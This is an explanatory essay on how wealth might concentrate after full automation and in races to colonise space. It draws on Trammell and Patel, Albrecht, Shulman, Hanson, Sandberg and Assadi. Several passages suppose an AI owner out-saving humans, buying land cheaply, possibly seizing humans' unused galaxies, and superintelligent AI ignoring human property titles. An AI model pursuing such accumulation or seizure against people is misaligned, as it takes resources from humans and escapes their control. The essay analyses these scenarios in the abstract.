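Trammell and Patel argue that capital and labour have been complements so far, whereas Piketty holds that they were substitutes. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports Trammell and Patel's view, at least for the United States. They also point out that if capital could already replace labour easily, each advance in technology would have raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. Piketty's main evidence is that Britain and France had relatively little capital in the mid-twentieth century, when capital's share of income also dipped. Trammell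 and Patel think heavy regulation of capital in that period, among other things, could explain the fall in capital's share.

### What full automation changes

Full automation makes capital a gross substitute for labour, and the share of income going to capital owners approaches 100%. In a January 2026 note, Trammell and Patel defined full automation as a state in which machines could make every good, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but those wages would be a tiny part of total income.

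Income inequality would then jump to at least the level of wealth inequality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, which would gain more from automation than the houses that make up about half of poorer Americans' wealth. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95, even if everyone saved and earned alike from then on. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

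Trammell and Patel do not expect the distribution of wealth to settle, because some people will save more than others and large investors will probably earn higher returns than small ones. Two things that have broken up fortunes in the past would also weaken. Founders of new companies now displace some of the old rich, but that would stop once investors owned machines that did the founders' work. And a family that squandered its fortune could no longer rebuild it by working, so they expect more parents to set up trusts that keep heirs from spending quickly.

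Trammell has since played down the gap in returns. In the 2026 *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel worried that ordinary people could no longer buy a share of the whole economy because so much of the growth was in private companies. Trammell replied that, excluding the smallest firms, private companies still account for well under 20% of the total value of US firms, and that AI might make it cheaper to go public. He guessed that investing in the whole market would keep getting easier. If he is right, the argument depends mostly on differences in saving.

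### The Kelly rule

People who save equally can end up with very different fortunes if they take different risks. An investor who follows the Kelly rule chooses the strategy that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. Because investment gains multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, this strategy has the highest long-run growth rate.

Suppose that once a year every owner can stake part of their wealth on a fair coin. On heads they get back three times the stake, and on tails they lose it. An owner who starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction s finishes with 1 + 2s or 1 − s. The expected logarithm is

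½ ln(1 + 2s) + ½ ln(1 − s)

which is highest when s is one quarter.

| Fraction staked | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Wealth after one of each | Average wealth after one toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but only because a few people win enormous amounts, and almost everyone who keeps doing it goes bankrupt. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the Kelly investor has 361 times their starting wealth, someone who stakes 10% each time has 47 times theirs, and someone who stakes half is back where they started. In the long run, the 10% staker falls behind the Kelly investor about as fast as if they had made the Kelly investor's bets and consumed a third of their income.

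Luck can upset this ranking for a while. After ten tosses, the owner who stakes half has a 38% chance of being ahead of the Kelly investor. After 100 tosses the chance is about 4%, and after 1,000 it is less than one in ten million. Trammell and Patel state the general result that, among people who save at the same rate and can make the same investments, those who invest in roughly the Kelly way will almost certainly own 99% of everything, or any other fraction short of the whole, given enough time. An owner also has to know the odds to follow the rule, and one who misjudges the coin incurs the kind of penalty that Blume and Easley calculate.

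The rule doesn't suit everyone. Somebody who would be miserable after losing a quarter of their savings may sensibly stake less. Trammell and Patel advise people who are not among the richest, but want a noticeable share of the future, to take unusually large risks. They add that such people will probably go bust, but have no other hope of catching up.

### The eventual owners

Trammell and Patel conclude that the world will go to those who start out richest, who are most patient or save as if they were, who invest in the most Kelly-like way, and who are most willing and able to commit themselves to all this. (If governments permanently capped inequality, they think the people with the most children might inherit it.)

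In the two-owner example, humans' only clear advantage is that they start with 99% of the wealth. The AI system is more patient, and Trammell and Patel note that AI systems may find it much easier than humans to commit to a policy. Either side might invest in the Kelly way, and humans could do so simply by following an AI adviser.

Patel extended the argument to AI systems and the companies that run them. He said that those that prefer to grow will become more common, and that a few would be enough for their preferences to dominate the economy, because their part of it would grow fastest. Imas granted that the argument holds for anyone who wants accumulation for its own sake. He also argued that if people came to have all the capital goods they wanted, returns would fall and rich people would consume more. Trammell added that high returns can be partly an illusion. If one robot builds a hundred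 in a year but the price of robots falls by 99%, their owner can buy no more concert tickets than before. The owner might then stop saving, unless robots were all they wanted.

### Whether wages have to vanish

Trammell and Patel's argument is strongest if labour's share of income goes to zero. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks this requires extreme assumptions. Either capital and labour are perfect substitutes (an infinite σ), so humans keep no comparative advantage in any task, or σ only has to exceed 1 but capital has to grow without bound. Unbounded growth requires the return on one more machine to exceed depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting, however many machines there already are.

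Fast progress makes this harder because it makes equipment obsolete. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, and if savers also demand a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% a year. A robot factory that could copy itself every year would easily earn that much, but one that took four years would not. If returns fell below 33%, accumulation would stop. Capital's share of income might then settle at 60% or 70%, a middle case that he says Trammell and Patel skip. A saver with no time preference would still need 30%, because it demands nothing for waiting but still has to replace its machines.

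The middle case would make a large difference to the two owners. Suppose wages stay at 30% of income in an economy that keeps growing, humans receive all of them, and humans consume half of their total income. Humans keep pace with the AI system when their consumption equals their wages, because they then reinvest everything their wealth earns. For that to happen, they must earn as much from capital as from wages, or 30% of world income. Since capital earns 70% of world income in total, they must own 30/70 of it, or about 43%. Above that level their share falls, and below it their share rises. If wages were only 5% of income, the same calculation would leave humans with about 5% of wealth, so they would lose nearly all of their share well before wages fell to zero percent of income.

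Trammell considered the case for high wages in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with an example that goes against him. Let K be the capital goods a person consumes and L the services they want from a human, such as live music, and let their satisfaction be

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Human services can never add more than a tenth of what capital goods can. But prices depend on the value of the last unit bought, which falls quickly for machine-made goods as they become plentiful. With L fixed at 1, labour's share of spending rises from 9% when K is 1 to 99% when K is 10.

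He still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, or at least to a very low level, though he says this would change little about who controls the future. People keep inventing new things to buy, so they don't run out of uses for capital. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, because rivals brought out new drinks rather than more of the same one. Enjoying human services also takes time, which people may prefer to spend on something better that machines provide.

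Trammell argues that once machines can build machines, a single buyer who never has enough could in principle drive capital's share of income to 100%. His example is a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy minds as possible. The saver in the two-owner example would have the same effect, because it spends every dollar it earns on more capital and never hires workers such as musicians. Whether wages survive therefore depends partly on how much of the economy the saver already owns.

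Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's main remedy, a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. If savers stop saving whenever their after-tax return is too low, less capital gets built and workers' wages fall. Ordinary savers could protect themselves this way, but an AI system that saves at any positive return would keep saving and pay the tax. In another January 2026 addition, Trammell and Patel accepted that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital alone. But they think capital would still end up completely concentrated if large investors earned higher returns, so limiting wealth inequality requires a tax whose rate rises with wealth.

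### AI systems as owners

Trammell and Patel mostly have rich families and charitable trusts in mind. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists their stated premises and then those he thinks they leave unstated, including that humans survive, continue to hold most of the capital and make sensible decisions about it, and that property rights last indefinitely on any scale. He agrees that inequality grows without bound if all the premises hold, and calls this basic math, but he doubts that they would hold.

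If AI systems are allowed to own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it, because the best investors would be AI systems that someone had directed to maximize returns. If they aren't allowed to, he thinks they would have trouble doing business and the property system might stop working. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but leave out AI systems.

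Jan Kulveit, a reader of Trammell and Patel's essay, also expects AI systems to become the main owners. He argued that these systems would understand new kinds of capital better than humans do, and he thinks the human share will fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel assume that humans own the capital and hire AI systems to manage it. If so, equally good advice for everyone would make up for the gap in knowledge that Kulveit describes, but not for a difference in saving.

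Kulveit is equally sceptical that humans could use the state to take back some of the wealth. Trammell and Patel had suggested that people whose work was no longer needed might keep political power because they could still cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replied that such weapons endanger humans far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that a state facing this threat would have a reason to keep fewer humans around or control them more tightly. He also thinks human preferences could change with the culture. If so, c is not fixed, and AI systems that shape the culture might influence how much humans consume.

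These objections mostly support the claim that the most patient end up owning nearly everything. They change who the patient owners are, from thrifty dynasties to AI systems. Insecure property is the exception, because if force decides who owns what, saving at a high rate may matter little.

### The missing number of doublings

Trammell and Patel say they make no claim about how long growth will last after AI arrives. Their results describe what happens given unlimited time. If two equally rich families consumed 10% and 20% of their income and reinvested the rest, the thriftier family would be twice as rich as the other by the time a fortune with all its income reinvested had doubled 10 times. Both families would still be important at that point. After 50 such doublings, the thriftier family would be 32 times as rich. After 100, it would be about a thousand times as rich, and the other family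 would own about a tenth of a percent of their combined wealth.

The same applies to the AI system and the humans. If humans consumed a hundredth of their income instead of half, the AI system would need about 660 doublings of its own wealth to catch up, instead of 13. A permanent difference in saving guarantees that the more patient party eventually pulls ahead if growth continues, but growth may not last long enough.

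When Patel shared the essay he wrote with Trammell, he summarized their prediction as saying that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will control all the galaxies. For saving alone to bring this about, those investors must pull far ahead before the galaxies have owners, because saving can't create more galaxies. If people and AI systems divided up the galaxies after ten doublings of the economy, the less patient would still own a good part of them.

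## The view that erosion stops once everything is owned

After ten doublings of the economy, humans who consume half their income would own about 27% of all wealth. If the galaxies were divided in proportion to wealth at that point, humans would get about 27% of them. On this view, they would keep that share permanently, however much of their income they consumed afterwards.

A party that reinvests more than others gains share by building something new or by claiming something that had no owner. Once every reachable resource has an owner, each party can build only on what it already holds. During growth, a spender that lives within its income falls behind because others keep adding to the total. Once everything is owned, nobody can add to the total of stars and galaxies, and such a spender gives up none of its own, so its share of them stays the same.

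Shares of income can still move for a while. Suppose humans own 80 galaxies and the AI system owns 20, and each has so far put 1/1024 of its resources to use. The AI system reinvests everything, so after its machines have doubled ten times its galaxies are full. The humans consume half their income, so their machines have doubled only five times and they are using 1/32 of what they own. If a galaxy in full use yields 1 unit of income, the AI system now earns 20 units and the humans earn 2.5. Their share of income has dropped from 80% to 11%. (Their share of wealth has dropped less, because unused galaxies also have a price.)

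But the humans still have room to grow after the AI system has run out. If they continue as before, they will fill their own galaxies in the same length of time again, and will then earn 80 units out of 100. Humans who consumed all their income would still own their 80 galaxies but would never use more than a thousandth of them.

### Owning before using

On this view, the date when resources get owners matters a great deal. The table shows the humans' share on that date if each party gets galaxies in proportion to its wealth, as would roughly happen in an auction.

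| Economy doublings before the galaxies have owners | Humans' share (c = 0.5) | Humans' share (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 79% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 97.9% |
| 15 | 5% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 1% | 95.5% |

Humans who consume a tenth of their income lose little by waiting, but those who consume half lose most of the galaxies if they wait from the fifth doubling to the fifteenth.

People could claim galaxies very early, because claiming a galaxy takes far less effort than using it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies outside it, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Each craft could carry an AI system and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival. They would also build a radio telescope array to receive further instructions,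 so the owner could decide later what to do with the place.

How the claims are settled matters as much as when they are settled. According to the essay, if whoever arrives first keeps what it finds, the groups with the most power at the start of space settlement would probably hold nearly everything from then on. In an auction, the richest would do best. A government could instead allocate the resources by some principle of fairness, though it might choose a bad one. *How to make the future better* warns that a country able to grab unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead into permanent material superiority.

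A government could also hand out paper titles to space resources before any spacecraft leaves, and it could do so in stages. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* notes that the team behind *AI 2040* floated giving out 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The essay itself proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process, so that people can correct mistakes between rounds.

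Whether such a delay hurts the spender depends on how the later rounds work. If a fifth of the galaxies were auctioned at each of the five dates in the table, humans with a c of 0.5 would end up with about 42% of them, compared with 99% if all were auctioned at the start. This calculation leaves out the value of titles won in earlier rounds. If the later rounds gave every person an equal amount, wealth would not matter. One reader objected that people could then clone themselves to collect more, and the essay's author suggested counting all the clones as one owner.

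### When natural resources earn most of the income

Owning natural resources now brings in only about 5% of world income, a figure Trammell and Patel take from a 2024 paper by Eden and Kuruc. They add that this share was much higher in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering. It would also be much higher if it included urban land, but most of that land's value comes from being near other people.

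Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise towards 100% based on reasoning about physical limits, since no such trend is visible yet. Near technological maturity, anyone can build another robot factory, but there is almost nowhere left to put it. Factory owners then bid against one another for sites until nearly all the income goes to the sites' owners. Trammell and Patel think the share could stay low for a long time before this happens.

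A party rich in machines and poor in land would lose from the change. Suppose the AI system owns 40% of the world's machines but only 1% of its natural resources, humans own the rest, and nobody earns wages. If a is the natural-resource share, then

AI system's share of income = 0.01 × a + 0.40 × (1 − a)

When a is 5%, the AI system receives about 38% of all income. As a rises, its share falls, although it has sold nothing and the humans have bought nothing. It could try to make up for this by building machines faster. The last column below is for the case where it has come to own 99% of all machines.

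| Natural-resource share of income | AI system's income share with 40% of machines | AI system's income share with 99% of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 94% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

Both columns end at 1%, which is its share of natural resources. Years of reinvestment would have raised its income in the meantime but not afterwards. The humans would have a small income for a long time and nearly all income at the end. Trammell and Patel describe a similar wait. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would probably not get more than 5% of world income for a long time, if ever. In practice they don't even own all of their own resources, and foreigners hold about half of South Africa's.

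An AI system that understood this would buy land while it was cheap. For $411,000, the price of the median American house, a buyer can get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If prices reflected only current income, all the world's natural resources would cost about 5% of all wealth, and an AI system with 1% of wealth could buy a fifth of them. Owners who saw the rise coming would ask for more, but perhaps not much more if returns were high, because at a return of 30%, a dollar of rent due in fifty years is worth about two millionths of a dollar today.

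### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman considered what would happen if nobody issued property titles and civilisations raced for the stars. In his scenario, two civilisations start near each other and spread out at about the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

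Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, even though the Locusts spend nothing on happiness. The Eudaimonians could expand at close to full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then divert resources to making happy lives.

Planning to be happy later would barely slow the Eudaimonians down. Both civilisations would spread using self-replicating probes, which arrive at a star, build more probes and launch them onwards. A probe needs an AI system and a store of information about navigation and technology, perhaps many exabytes. Instructions for what to do when expansion ends might add one part in a billion to that store, or the probe could carry an order to obey later messages. The rest of the probe could weigh far more than its data, so Shulman suggested that the instructions would slow it by about one part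 in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorites, supernovae and uneven gaps between stars would affect their progress far more.

He offered these numbers as illustrations, so they could be wrong. In one of his examples the civilisations start 10 light years apart, so the Eudaimonians have a head start of up to 10 light years on their own side of the sky. The table gives the distance over which the Locusts would make up that head start.

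| Eudaimonians' loss of speed | Distance at which the Locusts catch up |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion light years |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion light years |
| 1 in a million | 10 million light years |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 light years |

In an endless universe, any of these penalties would eventually shrink the Eudaimonians' share toward zero, just as any lasting difference in saving does to a spender's share under endless growth. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light years. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, colonization would end long before the Locusts caught up. At one in a billion, the Eudaimonians would lose some of their side of the sky, and at one in a million they would lose almost all of it. Shulman's conclusion therefore holds if his estimate is a hundred times too low,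 but not if it is a million times too low.

He also considered whether the Eudaimonians' goals might change as their probes copied themselves. Living things mutate often, but computers can correct errors by comparing several copies of the same data, which he thought would make serious mutations many orders of magnitude rarer.

The Locusts might also gain speed by wasting resources, for example by taking solar systems apart to build rockets with a minute chance of reaching the frontier. The economist Robin Hanson, who has modelled such races, calls this burning the cosmic commons. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do the same at first, wherever it won them more resources than it used up. As the universe filled, there would be less left to win, so they could cut back on this waste well before the end and would have no reason to waste the resources of the last places they reached.

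Unlike the humans in the two-owner example, the Eudaimonians put off nearly all their consumption until the race is over. Their probes travel at nearly the speed of light, so pausing to enjoy themselves for a total of ten years would use up a head start of 10 light years. One reader of Shulman's piece accepted the argument but thought the strategy required a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

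With secure titles, the spender would not have to wait. Christiano pointed out that our decisions shift the date of colonisation only by decades, which is very little in the life of a star. If a galaxy stays usable for 5 billion years, an owner who arrives 50 years late loses a hundred-millionth of that time. In Shulman's race, a 50-year delay would be five times the Eudaimonians' head start, and they would find nearly every galaxy already taken. Christiano's remark is about how much civilisation as a whole can reach, so it supports the third view only if nobody else has claimed the latecomer's galaxy first.

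### Secure titles and owners who keep them

Property titles keep shares fixed only if other parties respect them or cannot take the property. Forethought's essay relies mainly on the second possibility. If star systems are much easier to defend than to seize, each owner can hold its own indefinitely without help from a court. Castles and later trenches gave defenders a similar advantage, but each time attackers eventually found new weapons. The essay argues that there would be no new weapons to find after technological maturity, so an advantage that defenders still held at that point could last.

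If defence is not that strong, someone has to enforce the law across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* takes up the suggestion, from the space supplement to *AI 2040*, of putting a superintelligent guard on every probe sent to colonise another star system. The guard would stop the new colony from launching probes at resources that others own. It would have to travel with the colonists, because a distant government would learn of a theft too late to punish it. The guards would need to be in place before the first probes left, and every party able to launch probes would have to accept them.

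Sceptics doubt that superintelligent AI would respect human property titles. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. In the same collection of replies, Oliver Habryka adds that property rights have not held up through changes this large in the past. The objection is weaker if those enforcing the titles are also superintelligent and loyal to the law, but then the view that erosion stops depends on somebody having solved the alignment problem.

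Even with perfect property titles, the spender can still lose its share by selling it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* compares freely tradable claims on space to the vouchers for shares in state companies that ordinary Russians received after the Soviet Union fell. Most people sold cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. The *AI 2040* supplement suggests a waiting period before people can sell. The essay would ban sales altogether, along with workarounds such as thousand-year leases and borrowing against the claim. It compares this ban to existing laws that stop people from selling their organs or signing over their Social Security benefits.

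Such a ban would also block trades that benefit both sides. The author accepts this and expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, even if they only mine it and send the output back to Earth. The ban would matter most to the humans with 80 galaxies when the AI system had filled its own 20. The AI system would then have eight times their income and nothing left to build on, while they would own 77.5 galaxies' worth of resources they had not yet used.

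## The view that competition continues past the limit

The humans with 77.5 galaxies' worth of unused resources keep them only if the AI system cannot take them. On the fourth view, it might find a way to take them, and the two could also race for places that nobody owns yet. That race could start after the economy around one star has stopped growing, because nearly every other star could still have no owner.

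### Hanson's model of the race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes colonists who hop between "oases", places rich in resources such as stars. They travel in self-replicating probes called seeds, and each colony grows for a while before launching its own seeds towards oases further out. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

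The colonists choose how long to stay, how far to send their seeds, and how fast and how tough to make them. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

Here R(s) is what the colony has built up after staying for s years, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. If seeds fly x light years at speed v, one generation takes

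T = s + x/v

years, and the colonists advance at an average speed of x/T.

The colonists at the leading edge are those with the highest x/T that still keeps G at 1 or above. Hanson shows that G at the edge is exactly 1, so on average only one seed from each oasis founds a new colony. If G were 2, some colonists could use the spare seeds to fly a little further or leave a little sooner, and they would pull ahead. Eventually only colonists with no spare seeds remain in front, and this selection effect drives his results.

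In this example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of them die every 10 light years. The colony growth figures in this table are invented.

| Years at each oasis | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives (light years) | Years of flight | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 100 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 32,768 | 150 | 300 | 0.375 |

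Colonists who leave after 20 years have too few seeds to get far. Those who stay for a century have plenty, but the extra 50 years of growth let them travel only 50 light years farther. Hanson proves more generally that if the death rate in flight is constant, leading colonists do not launch until their colony's growth has begun to slow. He infers that colonists who followed the same strategy would not leave our solar system in earnest until growth here had slowed too.

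If toughening seeds halved their death rate, 32 seeds could replace 1,024, so a colony would spend up to 32 times as many resources on each. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

Consumption slows a colony only slightly. Suppose some colonists use half of what they build for comfort and launch 512 seeds instead of 1,024. Their range falls from 100 light years to 90, and their average speed from 0.400 to 0.391 of light speed. But the first to arrive takes the whole oasis, so even a speed loss of about 2% is serious. Thriftier colonists would make up a 10-light-year head start within about 460 light years and reach new oases first from then on.

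Hanson's other main equation gives the value, U, of founding a colony at a given place and time:

U(here, now) = the highest possible value of G × Q × U(next oasis, on arrival)

Q is the chance that a seed finds its target unoccupied. All of a colony's value comes from its descendants, not from enjoying the oasis. When the whole wave of colonists moves at a steady speed, the equation implies that the colonists are infinitely patient with any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. Colonists at the front would therefore share the AI system's lack of time preference, at least for such investments.

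### What the race would burn

Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Colonists would use up whatever supports fast growth and hurry after the leading edge instead of settling down. They would leave most of a star's mass and light alone because collecting it takes too long.

Hanson wrote the paper partly to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter blocks less than 1% of each star's light. He argues that a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our region long ago and left this much unused.

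Hanson does not estimate what fraction of resources racers would destroy in the places they reach, though the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests most of them. His model allows the fraction to be very small. If colonists captured all of a Sun-like star's light for 1,000 years and then moved on, they would use about a ten-millionth of the light it gives off in its ten-billion-year life.

Hanson's analysis mostly leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave left. He calls this perhaps its most serious gap. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume that the first wave reaches.

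### Behind the leading edge

In his 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson uses the same model to picture life a million years from now. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants. Life at the frontier would be as hard as it is for most wild animals, because luxuries use resources that could speed up travel or growth.

Most colonists would eventually fall behind the front. Latecomers find the best oases occupied, so they send out more seeds, which fly more slowly and less far. They also gamble on plans that are unlikely to work but might return them to the front. If every colony behaved like this, the region behind the front would contain little except wreckage and abandoned settlements.

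But a colony can sometimes leave a few members behind without losing its place in the race. Hanson thinks this is likely, since competition selects against it only weakly. The members left behind would soon fill the empty region with developed colonies.

The first settlers would also be hard to remove. Hanson assumes that travel between oases takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed one would use more than it yields. An attacker might need few resources to destroy a colony with long-range weapons, but would not gain the colony's resources. The first settlers could therefore hold out indefinitely, and each group's share of a region would depend on how often its ancestors at the frontier had left people behind.

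This part of the chapter is closer to the third view than the fourth, because shares change during the race and then mostly stay fixed. Hanson adds that selection among the settlers might eventually favour some over others, but he does not work out how.

### Whether expansion favours some values

If competition favours certain behaviour, it may also favour the values that lead to it. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most powerful civilisations and AI systems will tend to be those whose values best suit expansion. Someone who values expansion for its own sake will probably colonise more than someone who considers space probes a form of pollution.

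The post distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. Competition between humans and an AI system that set out from the same solar system is an example of the first, and competition between our descendants and aliens would be an example of the second. If a civilisation locks in its values before its most expansionist members have gained much of an advantage, only selection between civilisations remains. Otherwise, according to the post, selection within civilisations should matter far more, since there is much more room for it.

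In the two-owner example, the owners would have to fix both their values and how much say each of them has. The AI system's values never change, yet it still gains on the humans.

The post's author considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. AI could speed up selection within a civilisation, and people today may be unusually free to hold values that do not help them compete. But parties with very different aims might all colonise first and pursue those aims later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do.

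One reader guessed that the effect is fairly weak within civilisations and extremely weak between them, and said that the people now trying to control the most powerful AI seem more grabby than average, but not drastically so. The author replied that the relevant competition has hardly begun, because nobody is racing for space yet. Another reader worried that winning might require steps that some values forbid. For example, if developing the best technology meant covering half of all planets with computer chips, a civilisation that found this abhorrent would lose to one that did not.

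### The energy cost of racing

Another comment on the post was that, with good enough propulsion, even a mildly expansionist civilisation would travel at nearly the speed of light. Rivals more eager to expand could then hardly go any faster, although they could spend far more energy trying.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works out what speed costs. The energy needed to accelerate a probe of mass m to speed v is

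E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light, and mc² is the energy released by converting the probe's entire mass.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Energy (multiples of mc²) | Years to travel 1,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1,001 |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 1,000.1 |

On a trip of 1,000 light-years, going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and saves about nine years. Those years matter very little to an owner with no rivals, but they could decide who gets the star if a rival is heading there too. Because the extra speed takes so much energy, racing could be very wasteful, or the racers could stop accelerating after using little of what they own.

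*Relativistic Colonization*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a race between space probes that its author fears would burn a large proportion of the reachable resources, perhaps most, as rocket fuel. The probes would gather matter and copy themselves without stopping, and each would gain by going faster than its rivals. To use the matter they pass, they must bring it up to their own speed by pushing other matter the opposite way, which makes that other matter hard for later arrivals to use.

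A commenter replied that a probe flying straight at 0.99 of light speed would beat one that flew at 0.999 but made detours to refuel. At those speeds, a detour that lengthened the route by 1% would cancel the faster probe's advantage. The author answered that probes could stop rarely enough to keep their average speed above 0.9 of light speed.

Sandberg concludes that powering very fast probes would take a tiny part of the resources within reach. The energy needed grows roughly in proportion to γ, but the matter available grows with the cube of the settled region's radius. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million would require matter from a region only 464 times as wide. A single solar system's mass could send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of a million billion stars at about 96% of light speed.

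Probes also run into other limits before energy becomes scarce. They have to carry fuel to slow down at their destination, so even with a perfect engine, a probe travelling at a γ of 10 must weigh about 20 times as much as its payload. Interstellar dust and gas do more damage at higher speeds.

Below those limits, a small difference in wealth can decide who wins. Sandberg finds that if two groups with the same technology start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one takes everything by sending a slightly faster probe to each of its rival's targets. Humans would get every galaxy with 51% of wealth and none with 49%, whereas an auction would give them a share of galaxies roughly equal to their share of wealth. If humans consumed half their income, their share of wealth would fall below half after about eight doublings of the economy. The poorer group's best options are to launch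 in secret or concentrate on a few targets.

Once both groups fly at the highest possible speed, extra wealth can only buy more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets and says this kind of race could consume any amount of resources.

In a simple hypothetical contest, humans own 99% of one galaxy, the AI system owns 1%, and they compete for a second galaxy of equal value. Each side turns some of its holdings into probes and wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the probes. The AI system does best by spending everything. The humans' best reply is to spend 0.09 of a galaxy, which wins them 90% of the new one.

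The humans finish with 1.8 galaxies and the AI system with 0.1, so the AI system's share rises from 1% to about 5%, although the humans consumed nothing. Strategy-stealing, which here means copying the AI system and spending everything, would have preserved the humans' 99% share but left them with only 0.99 of a galaxy, a little over half as much. Two equally rich owners would waste more, because each would spend a quarter of a galaxy on probes.

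### Ending the race by agreement

If the humans and the AI system agreed to divide the second galaxy 90 to 10 instead of racing for it, both would do better, with the humans having 1.89 galaxies and the AI system 0.11. But each would have to trust the other not to launch anyway.

Hanson's 2008 chapter suggests that they would need to agree early. While the economy around Earth is growing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. This becomes harder as growth there slows. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre have little effect on what they do. A strong government could prevent this by keeping all colonists to one standard set of aims, and colonisation would be slow if they all wanted it to be.

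In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi studies this kind of control more generally. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and he gives the spread of agriculture as a historical example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, and their larger populations gradually displaced the hunter-gatherers.

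He considers three things that could prevent such a future.

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. It would have to last, since even a million years is a tiny part of the time that Earth will remain habitable.
- Separate powers could coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
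- Defence could be so much easier than attack that people could ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Assadi then gives a lower limit for the probability of an evolutionary future, on the view that it would be inevitable without any of these safeguards:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

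Someone who put each of these at 50% would have to give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 12.5%. Assadi argues that only someone very confident in at least one of the safeguards can dismiss the possibility. He does not argue for particular numbers.

Each safeguard would face difficulties in space. Colonists light years apart could not watch one another in time, as the fishers of Alanya could. Assadi mentions a proposal for "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements, but one side might sabotage the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but could be made to accept fake warheads as real ones. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a weapon.

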